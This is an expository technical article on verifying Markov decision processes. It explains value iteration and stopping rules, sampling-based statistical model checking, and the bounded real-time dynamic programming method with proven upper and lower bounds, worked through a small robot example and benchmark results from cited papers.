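# Using machine learning to verify Markov decision processes and their policies without exploring every state

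## What is verified, and why every state is normally visited

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system in which choices have random outcomes. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each action in each state. MDPs came from operations research and control theory, and they are also the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions work well. Engineers use them to model network protocols that lose messages, robots that sometimes slip, and distributed algorithms that make random choices.

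Verifying an MDP means computing, with a stated guarantee, how likely the system is to reach some set of target states, such as a crash or a finished task. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking, and widely used model checkers include PRISM, Storm and mcsta. The standard algorithms store a number for every state. Since a model with only a few components can have billions of states, researchers have tried to use machine learning for some of the work. A program may learn from simulated runs which states matter, or a neural network may propose a policy or a proof. The guarantee such a method can still give depends on which part of the computation is learned.

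### A robot with two routes

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) introduces MDPs with a robot on a grid that sometimes moves north when commanded to move east. A version with four places is small enough to work through by hand. The robot begins at Start and should reach Site. It can go directly over rough ground, which leads to Site with probability 0.5 and to Ditch, which it can never leave, with probability 0.5. Or it can take a detour, which leads to Ledge with probability 0.8 and leaves it at Start with probability 0.2. Its only action at Ledge is to cross, which leads to Site with probability 0.7, back to Start with probability 0.2 and to Ditch with probability 0.1.

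A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once a policy fixes the robot's choice at Start, only chance determines what happens next, and the resulting random system is called the induced Markov chain. If the robot always goes direct, it reaches Site with probability 0.5. If it always takes the detour, it may move back and forth between Start and Ledge, but it eventually ends up in Site or Ditch. Site is seven times as likely, so the robot reaches it with probability 7/8, or 0.875. This is the value of Start, the highest probability of reaching the target under any policy. Using memory or choosing actions at random cannot raise it, because for reachability there is always an optimal policy that always picks the same action in a given state.

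Verifying an MDP means finding the best and worst probabilities over all policies, here 0.875 and 0.5. Verifying a single policy requires only the probability in the Markov chain it induces. For an MDP, which extreme matters depends on who controls the choices. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, distinguish planning from verification in the usual sense. In planning, the engineer controls the choices and looks for a good policy. In verification, an adversary controls them, and the highest probability of unsafe behaviour must stay below a threshold.

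The probability that a given policy reaches a goal can be well below the maximum over all policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses Orchard, a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning gets all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, while the best policy for the cherries alone achieves 0.912. The first figure applies to a player who intends to follow the winning policy, and the second is the most that any player could achieve.

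### The Bellman equation, step by step

The value V of every state satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. V(s) is 1 if s is a target state, and otherwise

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In words: average the values of the possible next states for each action, then take the best action. For the robot, with V(Site) = 1 and V(Ditch) = 0, this gives

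V(Start) = max(0.5, 0.8 · V(Ledge) + 0.2 · V(Start)) and V(Ledge) = 0.7 + 0.2 · V(Start).

Value iteration, the usual way to solve such equations, starts with 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand side.

| Step | Start | Ledge | Better action at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 | direct |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.800 | detour |
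| 3 | 0.772 | 0.832 | detour |
| 4 | 0.820 | 0.854 | detour |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.864 | detour |

After n steps, the number at Start is the highest probability of reaching Site within n moves. It rises towards 0.875 as n grows but never exceeds it. The best action changes along the way, because going direct looks better until the number at Start reflects the good chance of reaching Site from Ledge. The algorithm normally visits every state because the numbers at Start and Ledge depend on each other, and in a larger model a state many moves away may determine the result.

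The equation can have more than one solution, and the value is the smallest of them. Suppose the robot can also wait at Start, which changes nothing. This adds a third option to the equation for Start, V(Start) itself, and every number from 0.875 up to 1 then solves it. Waiting for ever never gets the robot to Site, so 1 is not the true value even though it solves the equation. Value iteration from below still finds 0.875, but iteration that starts from 1 stays at 1. Sets of states in which a policy can stay for ever, called end components, are the main obstacle to computing upper bounds.

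### When to stop

The estimates in value iteration usually approach the true value without reaching it, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. For years, model checkers stopped once a step changed no estimate by more than a threshold, by default 10⁻⁶ in most tools. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that this threshold has in general no formal relation to the error in the result. The estimates can change slowly while they are still far from the true value.

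Suppose that, at each step, a system in some state reaches the target with probability 10⁻⁷, falls into a sink with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays where it is. It is equally likely to end in the target or the sink, so the state's value is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and computes 10⁻⁷ after one step. If the stopping threshold is 10⁻⁶, the algorithm stops there and reports 10⁻⁷, because the change is below the threshold. Coming within 10⁻⁶ of the true value would take about 66 million steps. With a relative threshold, which divides the change by the current estimate, the algorithm still stops too early, after about 910,000 steps, and reports 0.083.

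PRISM and Storm have both made this error. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran them on a small MDP whose value is exactly 0.75. At a threshold of 10⁻⁶ both returned 0.7248, and a user could not tell from the result that it was wrong in the second decimal place. Tightening the threshold to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, again with no guarantee. The sound remedy is to compute an upper bound as well and stop when the two bounds are close, which took both tools roughly 300,000 iterations on the same MDP.

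Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough comparison of the standard algorithms in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*. They recommend "(optimistic) value iteration" as a sensible default, where the optimistic variant guesses an upper bound from the lower one and then checks the guess. Plain value iteration was the fastest method on their 80 benchmark problems, but it gave 5 wrong results (relative error above 0.001) in Storm and 7 in mcsta. The optimistic variant solved 77 of the 80 problems in Storm with no wrong results. In mcsta it gave 2 wrong results, and interval iteration, which moves both bounds at once, gave 12. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in mcsta's treatment of end components, which can make even a sound algorithm return wrong results.

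Hartmanns and colleagues also tested linear programming, which has the better worst-case running time in theory. With default settings, the best solver, Gurobi, got 47 of the 80 problems right, while plain value iteration in Storm got 74. In another run, which split each model into parts and solved them one after the other, Gurobi got up to 61 right. On a separate set of 200 numerically difficult models from runtime monitoring, linear programming and policy iteration (which improves one policy repeatedly) clearly beat value iteration. They advise anyone stuck on one particular MDP to try a few different configurations instead of trusting the default. They also constructed a family of models on which every method they tried fails in ordinary floating-point arithmetic once the model is long enough. With about 40 states, plain value iteration already reports 0.5 where the value is 2/3.

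### Why memory runs out

All of those benchmarks fit in the computer's memory. Hartmanns and colleagues restricted their study to such models and left out methods that build only part of an MDP because they regard those methods as a separate improvement. The recommended default therefore applies to models that can be built in full.

Many MDPs have too many states to build in full. A modelling language describes an MDP by a few variables and rules, and the model checker generates the states by starting from the initial one and following every action until it finds no new states. When a parameter rises, the description hardly grows, but the number of states can grow enormously. Volk and colleagues get 90 states for Orchard with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and the raven two steps away. With four kinds, four pieces of each and the raven five steps away, they get 22,469. Adding independent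 components can increase the number even faster, because their state counts multiply. One robot on a ten-by-ten grid has 100 positions, three robots have a million joint positions and five have ten billion. At eight bytes per number, a single list of values for the five robots takes up 80 gigabytes, not counting the transitions.

Brázdil and colleagues put the practical limit of value iteration at a few million states, because of both memory and time. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) also identifies these two constraints, and reports that performance drops markedly once the model no longer fits into memory. A program that runs out of memory usually returns no result, however long the user is willing to wait.

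Some methods shrink a model without learning. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the states in Orchard. Decision diagrams store regular structure compactly. Volk and colleagues fit Orchard's 44,954 transitions into a diagram of 946 nodes. Both methods depend on the model having the right kind of regularity. Merging states took more time than it saved in almost every case on the benchmarks of Hartmanns and colleagues.

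### Lower bounds are cheap, upper bounds are not

A method that leaves states out has to account for what they might contribute, and the lower and upper bounds on the value differ in this respect. Any single policy gives a lower bound. If going direct gets the robot to Site with probability 0.5, then the maximum over all policies is at least 0.5. A poor policy gives a weak bound, but the bound is still valid as long as the probability in the policy's induced Markov chain is correct. A learner can therefore use any method to find the policy.

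An upper bound of 0.9 means that no policy reaches the target with probability above 0.9. A hundred states with two actions each allow 2¹⁰⁰ policies, even counting only those that choose actions based on the current state alone, which is too many to try one by one. Brázdil and colleagues note that methods which sample policies and simulate them yield only a statistical estimate of a lower bound. This limitation matters most when the target is a crash, because a lower bound can show that a system is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound.

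One can prove an upper bound without listing policies. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, assign a number to every state and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. If no number goes up, every number is an upper bound on the value of its state. For the robot, suppose the numbers are 0.9 at Start and 0.88 at Ledge. Ledge gives 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.88, which is unchanged, and Start gives at most 0.8 · 0.88 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.884, which is below 0.9. These two calculations prove the bounds for every policy. But the test has to hold in every state, so the number of calculations still grows with the number of states.

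The reverse test, which checks that the numbers do not go down when one applies the equation, does not prove lower bounds. With the waiting action, the numbers 1 at Start and 0.9 at Ledge pass this test, but the claim of 1 is still false. For a lower bound on the maximum, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require a count of steps that proves the actions behind the claimed numbers can lead to the target. Waiting does not lead to the target, so the claim of 1 fails this requirement. A concrete policy is evidence of the same kind.

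### Guide, candidate or answer

A learned predictor can enter this computation in three places, and its mistakes have a different price in each.

When learning is used as a guide, it only determines the order of the search. Brázdil and colleagues simulate runs of the MDP, choosing in each state an action with the highest current upper bound, and then update the bounds along the run using the model's exact probabilities. In the robot example, going direct may have the highest upper bound at first, but one update lowers it to 0.5, and later runs try the detour. A bad guide wastes time, and the algorithm may never finish if the guide neglects an important action forever. But a bad guide cannot cause a false bound, because the bounds come from the exact updates.

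When the predictor proposes a candidate, a separate computation accepts or rejects it. The candidate may be a policy or a set of upper bounds, such as 0.9 and 0.88. If a neural network had proposed 0.86 for Start and 0.872 for Ledge, the check would have failed because the detour yields about 0.870 at Start. Such a mistake results in a failed attempt and perhaps another round of training. But the guarantee depends entirely on the check, and a check that looks at only a sample of the states can accept a false proposal.

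When the predictor supplies the final answer, no later step corrects its errors. If a network estimates the highest probability of a crash under any policy as 0.01 and the true value is 0.1, someone may deploy an unsafe system. New simulated runs can reveal such an error for one fixed policy, up to a stated confidence, but simulating a few policies does not check the others.

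## Early sampling and learning methods, which bounded the answer from one side

Planning researchers used simulated runs to guide computations on MDPs long before anyone did so for verification. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) introduced real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which looks for a low-cost way to get from a fixed start state to a goal. Every action has a cost, and the algorithm stores an estimate of the remaining cost for each state it meets, starting with estimates that are too low. In each simulated run, it takes the action with the lowest estimated total cost and updates the estimates along the way, so it can ignore states that low-cost policies never visit. *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* points out that the algorithm converges only in the limit.

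RTDP bounds the cost only from below, and a policy that follows its estimates can be useless. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) gives an example with two actions. The first costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. The second costs 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, so reaching the goal costs 100 on average. Suppose the estimate starts at 10, as if the second action always succeeded. The first action then appears to cost 1 + 10 = 11 and the second 10 + 0.9 · 10 = 19. RTDP picks the first action, which raises the estimate by 1, and keeps doing so until the estimate reaches 90.

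McMahan and colleagues therefore added an upper bound on the cost. Their bounded version of RTDP, called BRTDP, steers its runs towards states where the two bounds are far apart and stops when the bounds are close at the start state. If applying the Bellman equation raises none of the upper bounds, the policy that follows them has an expected cost no higher than those bounds.

Both algorithms make assumptions that suit planning. Some policy must reach the goal with certainty from every state, and any policy that can miss the goal must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. The robot with two routes violates the first assumption because it can never leave Ditch. It also violates the second if it can wait at Start at no cost. BRTDP also needs initial upper bounds, and finding them may mean visiting every state. McMahan and colleagues suggest using a known fallback, such as waiting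 for help, with the worst-case cost of failure as its bound. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues adapted BRTDP to verification in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). They knew of no earlier attempt to use such methods in verification.

### Simulating a Markov chain

Verification researchers had their own sampling technique, statistical model checking, which simulates a system many times and counts the runs that reach the target. For a Markov chain, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs N that keeps the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

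N = ⌈ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)⌉.

With ε = δ = 0.01, N is 26,492. The number of states does not appear in the formula, and the simulator generates states only when a run reaches them. Reducing the error ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises N to 2.6 million runs. Reducing δ, the allowed chance of exceeding that error, from 0.01 to 0.0001 while keeping ε at 0.01 less than doubles N. A sequential test usually needs fewer runs if the question is only whether the probability exceeds some threshold. Most of this work concerned whether a system reaches its target within a fixed number of steps, because a simulated run has to end.

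This method fails when the model includes choices. When the robot is at Start, the model gives no probability for going direct or taking the detour, so the simulator cannot continue without a policy. One early solution was to choose uniformly at random. The robot then reaches Site with probability 0.646, which is neither the minimum of 0.5 nor the maximum of 0.875, and more runs only make the estimate of that number more precise. Other early methods covered only models in which the choices do not affect the result, or maximised a discounted reward (one that counts later gains for less) instead of a probability.

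### Improving a policy by reinforcement

In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) ask whether the probability of a bad event stays below a threshold under every policy. They have a program try to learn a policy that pushes the probability above the threshold. The program starts by choosing actions uniformly at random and typically simulates 2,000 runs. For each state and action, it computes the share of runs using that pair in which the bad event happened. In the next round, the action with the highest share in each state gets most of the probability. The program averages the new probabilities with the old ones so that no action's probability drops to zero. After about 30 rounds, it fixes the most probable action in every state and applies ordinary statistical model checking to the resulting Markov chain.

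If this policy exceeds the threshold, it is a counterexample that an engineer can inspect. Otherwise the program starts again, and after T failed attempts it reports "Probably True". Henriques and colleagues set T = ln η / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and η is the acceptable risk of missing a counterexample. If p is 0.5, ten attempts reduce the risk to about 0.001. If p is 0.01, ten attempts miss the counterexample about nine times out of ten. Since nobody knows p for a new model, the confidence in a "Probably True" answer depends on a guess at p.

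The learner did well on models with a regular structure. In a mutual exclusion protocol with 100 processes and about 10³¹ states, it took less than two hours to find a policy that causes a violation with probability 0.987, where the maximum is 0.988. On one version of CSMA, a protocol for sharing a network cable, PRISM needed 16,244 seconds to compute the maximum of 0.93, while the learner refuted a threshold of 0.9 in 69 seconds. On a larger version, PRISM timed out, and only some of the learner's ten runs found a counterexample to a threshold of 0.95. The other runs wrongly reported that the threshold held. The learner did worse on large, randomly generated MDPs, where its best policies after five hours typically reached a violation probability of about 0.2, although more than 0.6 was possible in most cases.

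Henriques and colleagues state that their policies converge to an optimal one. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, object that the learning procedure "does not in general converge to the true optimum". They argue that it can settle on a local maximum, and that only the random restarts give it a chance to find something better. The objection seems justified. Henriques and colleagues argue that a round of improvement never makes the policy worse, but this does not guarantee that repeated rounds reach the best one. With their usual settings, an action whose sampled runs all failed loses half its probability in that round. An action that leads to success only if the right choice follows later can therefore become too rare to sample before the later choice improves. Henriques and colleagues also concede that they cannot tell how far a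 candidate policy is from the best one.

### Policies as random seeds

Legay and colleagues sampled whole policies at random instead. Storing an action for every state would take too much memory, so they represented each policy by a single integer, which takes up a few bytes however many states the model has. When a run reaches a state with several actions, the simulator feeds the integer and the state into a hash function and uses the output, a random-looking but repeatable number, to pick an action. With the integer 17 the robot might always go direct at Start, and with 18 it might always take the detour. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) extends the technique from probabilities to rewards.

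The highest of many estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Even if each estimate has only a 1% chance of being badly wrong, some of several thousand will be. Legay and colleagues point out that, without a correction, the highest estimate tends to 1 as the number of policies grows, whatever the true maximum is. Simulating each policy more often corrects for this. For 4,000 policies and ε = δ = 0.01, each policy needs 67,937 runs instead of 26,492, or about 270 million runs in total.

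Finding a good policy can be much harder. Suppose one policy in a million is near-optimal. The chance that n random policies all miss is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 when n is about 3.0 million. With the correction, each policy needs about 101,000 runs, or about 300 billion in total. Even a small model can have good policies this rare. If a policy must pick the right one of two actions in each of 20 states, only one policy in 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, succeeds. *Upper Bound of Policies for Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Mohagheghi, 2026) describes a chain of 48 such choices in which each mistake halves the probability of reaching the goal. A 90% chance of drawing even one policy that achieves at least half the maximum probability requires 13 trillion samples.

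*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) uses the runs more efficiently. With 100,000 runs per round, its program first tries 317 policies with 317 runs each. If the best one succeeds in, say, 20% of its runs, the program draws 20,000 new policies, simulates each five times and keeps those that succeed at least once. It then simulates the remaining policies using another 100,000 runs, drops the worse half, and repeats this step until the estimates are precise enough.

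On a wireless network protocol, smart sampling took 1.2 million runs per result, compared with 270 million for plain sampling. On a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, it estimated minimum probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 as 0.496 and 0.745, in a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores. D'Argenio and colleagues also tested it on the network protocols that Henriques and colleagues had used, though on different hardware. For the CSMA version with a maximum probability of 0.93, smart sampling took 8.6 seconds to show that some policy exceeds 0.9, compared with 69 seconds for the method of Henriques and colleagues. For a smaller version, smart sampling was slower, taking 737 seconds compared with 36 to show that some policy exceeds 0.85, just below the true maximum of 0.86.

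Smart sampling still depends on drawing a good policy. If one policy in a million is near-optimal, 20,000 draws have only a 2% chance of including one. For a self-stabilising algorithm, which lets a network recover from faulty states, the estimates by D'Argenio and colleagues differed from the true values by more than the intended 0.01.

### Why sampling gives no upper bound

Any single policy gives a lower bound on the maximum, so the best estimate minus ε is also a lower bound, with the stated confidence. D'Argenio and colleagues state that this confidence applies only to the sampled policies and not to their distance from the true optimum, so the method gives no upper bound. For a minimum, sampling gives only an upper bound.

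The most recent version, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), has the same limit. It handles several objectives at once, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery. The answer is a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which improving one objective always worsens another. The method estimates every objective for each sampled policy and builds a front from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, so, with the stated confidence, every point on this front is achievable. The optimistic ends do not give a valid outer bound, because the sample may have missed a better policy.

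If the program ran forever and could draw every policy, it would almost surely find all the optimal ones, but the user would not know when it had found them. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory. Knowing the probability of drawing an optimal policy would remove the limitation, but finding that probability essentially means solving the original problem.

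They tested 40 model instances, drawing fewer than 10,000 policies in each experiment. The table shows five of these instances. The time ranges cover different algorithms and settings. The last column gives the factor by which the worst point of the front differs from the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | States | Exhaustive checking | Policy sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
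| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | – |
| Deep sea treasure | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | over 1 h | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
| Fruit tree | about 2.7 billion | over 1 h | 2.7–11 s | unknown |

Sampling usually returned a front within seconds, even for models with billions of states, but the quality of the front varied widely. For breakable bottles, it was valid but nearly useless. Sampling was most needed on the fruit tree model, where exhaustive checking failed, but that failure also meant there was no true front to compare the sampled one with.

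### How many policies are enough

Mohagheghi proposes a way to calculate the necessary number of policies. One first samples some policies and measures how far each falls short of the optimum, averaged over the states of the model. If these errors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of policies with an error below ε is Φ((ε − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The number of samples needed to draw one of them with probability 1 − δ is then

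N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − Φ((ε − μ)/σ)).

This is the same calculation as for one policy in a million, except that the share of good policies is estimated from the normal curve. The curve can fit poorly at its far end, where the good policies are. In Mohagheghi's small example, which has six states with two actions each, the formula gives a sample size of 598, although only 64 policies exist. With 191 random draws, there is a 95% probability of finding any particular one of the 64. Measuring the errors also requires the optimal values, which are unknown for a large model. Mohagheghi suggests replacing them with approximations or, in the worst case, with 1 when the goal is a maximum.

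Mohagheghi applied the formula to twelve benchmark instances, using relative errors and ε = δ = 0.01. It required more than 10³⁰ policies for ten of them, and 5,750 and 1,375 for the other two, which were versions of a wireless network protocol. Mohagheghi also ran smart sampling on all twelve. Its absolute errors were 0.012 and 0.024 on the wireless instances, and 0.453 and 0.521 on two instances of the Firewire protocol. But on Zeroconf, a protocol for assigning network addresses, its error was zero even though the formula required more than 10¹³⁰ policies. This is probably because the formula averages the error over all states, while the question concerns only the initial state, whose value may depend on very few choices.

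## Exploring part of the model with proven bounds, 2014

Policy sampling gives no upper bound on the maximum. In 2014 Brázdil and colleagues combined simulated runs with a computation that does provide one. The program must know the model's exact probabilities but need not have built the whole model. It uses the runs to choose which states to work on and computes the bounds from the known probabilities, so unlucky runs cannot make the bounds wrong. Their paper also gives an algorithm for systems that a program can only sample, where the bounds hold with a chosen probability.

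The algorithm adapts BRTDP, a planning method by McMahan and colleagues. It learns a table of two bounds, L and U, for each action in each state it has visited. It uses no neural network and does not generalise from one state to another. Like a reinforcement learning algorithm, it improves its table through repeated runs and uses the table to choose what to try next.

### Updating the bounds along a run

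At the start, L is 0 and U is 1 for every action, except at the target, where both are 1, and at the sink, where both are 0 because the system can never reach the target from there. These initial bounds require no computation, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. Finding initial bounds was harder for McMahan and colleagues because their costs had no such natural limit.

The algorithm then repeats two phases. In the first, it simulates a run from the initial state. In each state, it picks the action with the highest U, choosing at random if there is a tie, and draws the next state using the model's probabilities. The run ends when it reaches the target or the sink. In the second phase, the algorithm goes back along the run from the last state to the first and recalculates both bounds for each action it took:

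U(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · U(s′) and L(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · L(s′).

Here U(s′) is the highest U of any action in s′, and L(s′) is the highest L. The algorithm stops when U − L in the initial state is below ε.

The robot with two routes shows how the bounds change. Suppose the first run takes the detour to Ledge and crosses to Site without slipping back. The algorithm first updates Ledge, whose U becomes 0.7 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.9 and whose L becomes 0.7. It then updates the detour, which gets a U of 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.92 and an L of 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56. The direct route still has a U of 1, so the second run takes it, and one update sets both of that route's bounds to 0.5. All later runs take the detour, and the table assumes they also reach Site without slipping back.

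| Run | Route | L at Ledge | U at Ledge | L at Start | U at Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detour | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| 2 | direct | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.920 |
| 3 | detour | 0.812 | 0.884 | 0.762 | 0.891 |
| 4 | detour | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.881 |
| 5 | detour | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
| 6 | detour | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.870 | 0.876 |

With ε = 0.01, the algorithm stops after six runs with bounds of 0.870 and 0.876, and the true value is 0.875. It converges faster because it updates the states of each run in reverse order. If it had updated Start before Ledge in the first run, U for the detour would have stayed at 1, because U at Ledge would still have been 1.

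Picking the action with the highest U is useful because L rises towards U if the action is good, and otherwise the updates lower U until another action looks better. The method therefore needs an upper bound throughout the search. Brázdil and colleagues point out in their 2024 rewrite of the paper that this rules out optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound only once the lower one seems to have settled.

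### When a million states can stay unexplored

The robot's model is too small for the search to leave anything out. A larger model might have an initial state with two actions. Action a leads to the target with probability 0.99, to the sink with probability 0.009, and into an unexplored region of a million states with probability 0.001. Action b leads to the target or the sink with probability 0.5 each.

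Suppose the first run picks a and reaches the target. The algorithm has not explored the region, so it uses 0 and 1 as the bounds for the region's entry state. This gives

L(a) = 0.99 · 1 + 0.009 · 0 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.99,

U(a) = 0.99 · 1 + 0.009 · 0 + 0.001 · 1 = 0.991.

The gap in the initial state is still 0.01, because b has a U of 1. The next run therefore picks b, and the update sets both of its bounds to 0.5. This rules out b, since its upper bound is now below the lower bound of a. The value is between 0.99 and 0.991, so with ε = 0.01 the search ends after two runs. The algorithm does not need to explore the region, because what happens inside it can change the result by at most 0.001.

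Now suppose action a leads to the region with probability 0.2, to the target with probability 0.791 and to the sink with probability 0.009 as before. The bounds for a are 0.791 and 0.991. Action b is still ruled out, but the gap is 0.2, and it falls below 0.01 only when the gap at the region's entry state is below 0.05. How much work this takes depends on the region. In an unfavourable case, the entry state leads with equal probability to each of the other states, and each of those leads straight to the target or the sink with its own probabilities. Every unvisited state then adds the same amount to the gap, so the search has to visit more than 95% of them. Because random runs would often return to states they had already visited, they would have to enter the region about 3 million times, which takes about 15 million runs. Building the whole model and running value iteration would be much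 faster.

Requiring greater precision can have the same effect. If the region keeps its original probability of 0.001 but ε is 10⁻⁶, the gap at the entry state must also fall below 0.001. In the unfavourable case, the search would have to visit more than 99.9% of the region.

A search can also save work by ruling out an action, and this saving does not depend on ε in the same way. Suppose b leads to the sink with probability 0.5 and into a second large region with probability 0.5. Then b's U is at most 0.5, whatever the region contains. Since a has an L of 0.99, the search never picks b again, and the second region stays unexplored even when ε is very small.

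### Why a bad guide costs only time

The bounds are correct throughout the search, whichever states it visits. They start out correct because every probability lies between 0 and 1. If the bounds of all possible next states are correct, their weighted average is a correct bound for the action, so updates keep the bounds correct. Updates also never loosen a bound. A user who stops the search early therefore gets a valid interval, though it may be wide.

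This argument holds however the algorithm chooses its states. In the 2024 rewrite, Brázdil and colleagues leave that choice open, and the chosen states need not even lie along a run. The simulator can also visit unlikely states much more often than it would if it followed the model's probabilities. BRTDP needs no correction for this because it does not count successful runs. Statistical model checking would need one to avoid a biased result, because its estimate is the share of runs that succeed.

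But a poor choice of states can stop the search from ever finishing. Suppose the simulator always tries the detour but never visits Ledge. U at Ledge stays at 1, and so does U for the detour, because 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 = 1. Going direct gives a lower bound of 0.5, so the algorithm reports that the value is between 0.5 and 1. This range is correct but wide, and more runs like these never narrow it.

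Termination therefore requires a fairness condition. The search must keep returning to the initial state, keep trying every action that repeatedly has the highest U, and keep visiting every possible next state of those actions. It can stop trying actions whose U has fallen permanently below another action's. Random runs that follow the highest U meet this condition with probability 1, so the search ends with probability 1, and whenever it ends, its answer is correct.

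The proof of termination is by contradiction and assumes that the target and the sink are the only end components. Suppose the gap in the initial state never closes. Among the states that the search keeps visiting, consider those where the gap remains largest. The gap in such a state is at most the average gap of the states its highest-U action can lead to. That average can equal the largest gap only if all of those next states have that gap too. The system could then stay among these states forever, so they would contain an end component. But the only end components are the target and the sink, where the gap is zero.

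The bounds may be correct even when the policy that picks the action with the highest U is bad. The rewrite has an example, shown here with concrete numbers. In the initial state, one action leads to the target or the sink with probability 0.5 each. The other stays in that state with probability 0.71 and leads to the sink with probability 0.29. Two updates lower the second action's U from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.504. With ε = 0.01, the search can stop there and correctly report a value between 0.5 and 0.504. But the second action still has the highest U, and a policy that always picks it never reaches the target. An engineer who wants a policy should instead pick the action with the highest L, which guarantees at least the reported lower bound.

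Brázdil and colleagues had included the policy that follows U in the output of their 2014 framework. Their rewrite also corrects several proofs. Some proofs in the original appendix were for slightly different algorithms from those in the main text, and the handling of merged end components was partly implicit. The guarantee for BRTDP still holds after these corrections.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding can push a computed upper bound slightly below the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this problem for the algorithm that updates both bounds in every state. Its proof also uses the fact that applying the Bellman equation to a valid bound gives another valid bound.

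### End components

Most realistic models contain other end components, and the basic algorithm can run forever on them. Brázdil and colleagues show this with two states, m₁ and m₂. The only action in m₁ leads to m₂. In m₂ the system can return to m₁ or leave, and leaving leads to the target or the sink with probability 0.5 each. Both states have value 0.5, because the system can reach the target only by leaving, and going back and forth first does not improve its chances.

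U nevertheless stays at 1 in both states. After one update, the action that leaves has a U of 0.5, but the action that returns to m₁ has the U of m₁, which is 1. m₁ has the U of m₂, which is also 1 because returning is still possible. Each value is 1 only because the other is, so no update lowers either. Value iteration from above got stuck in the same way when the robot could wait at Start. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that, on general MDPs, the upper bound often remains at the trivial value of 1.

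A guided search also gets stuck. Once the simulator has tried leaving, returning has the higher U, so the simulator always returns. The run then goes back and forth between m₁ and m₂ forever, and the algorithm never reaches its next update.

The algorithm solves this by merging the states of an end component into one. Within an end component, some policy gets from any state to any other with probability 1, so all the states have the same value. The algorithm removes the actions that keep the system inside and retains all those that can lead out, together with their bounds. In the example, the merged state has only the action that leaves, and both of its bounds are 0.5. The merged state becomes a target if the component contains a target state, and a sink if it has neither a target nor a way out. Merging preserves the value of every state because extra steps inside the component do not affect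 whether the system ever reaches the target.

Brázdil and colleagues look for end components during the search, because finding them all in advance would require the graph of the whole model, which a partial search is meant to avoid building. When a run exceeds a certain length, the program interrupts it and takes the states explored so far, along with their unexplored neighbours, which it treats as dead ends. A standard graph algorithm then finds the end components among these states, and the program keeps those that lie entirely within the explored states. Since the program has recorded every action and every possible next state for the explored states, each end component it keeps is also one in the full model.

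If the program searches for end components too early, it may find only part of a larger one. It can merge more states later, and the bounds are still valid until then. The user can experiment to choose the run length that triggers this search, since a poor choice also only slows the program down. Because the model has finitely many states, merging eventually stops. With this addition, BRTDP terminates with probability 1 on every finite MDP.

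### The same stopping rule for whole models

Haddad and Monmege independently proposed a two-sided stopping rule in *Reachability in MDPs* (2014). Their algorithm, interval iteration, builds the whole model, merges its end components and then updates L and U in every state at each step. It stops when the gap between L and U is at most ε in every state. Haddad and Monmege acknowledge the parallel work of Brázdil and colleagues, who credit both papers with the discovery.

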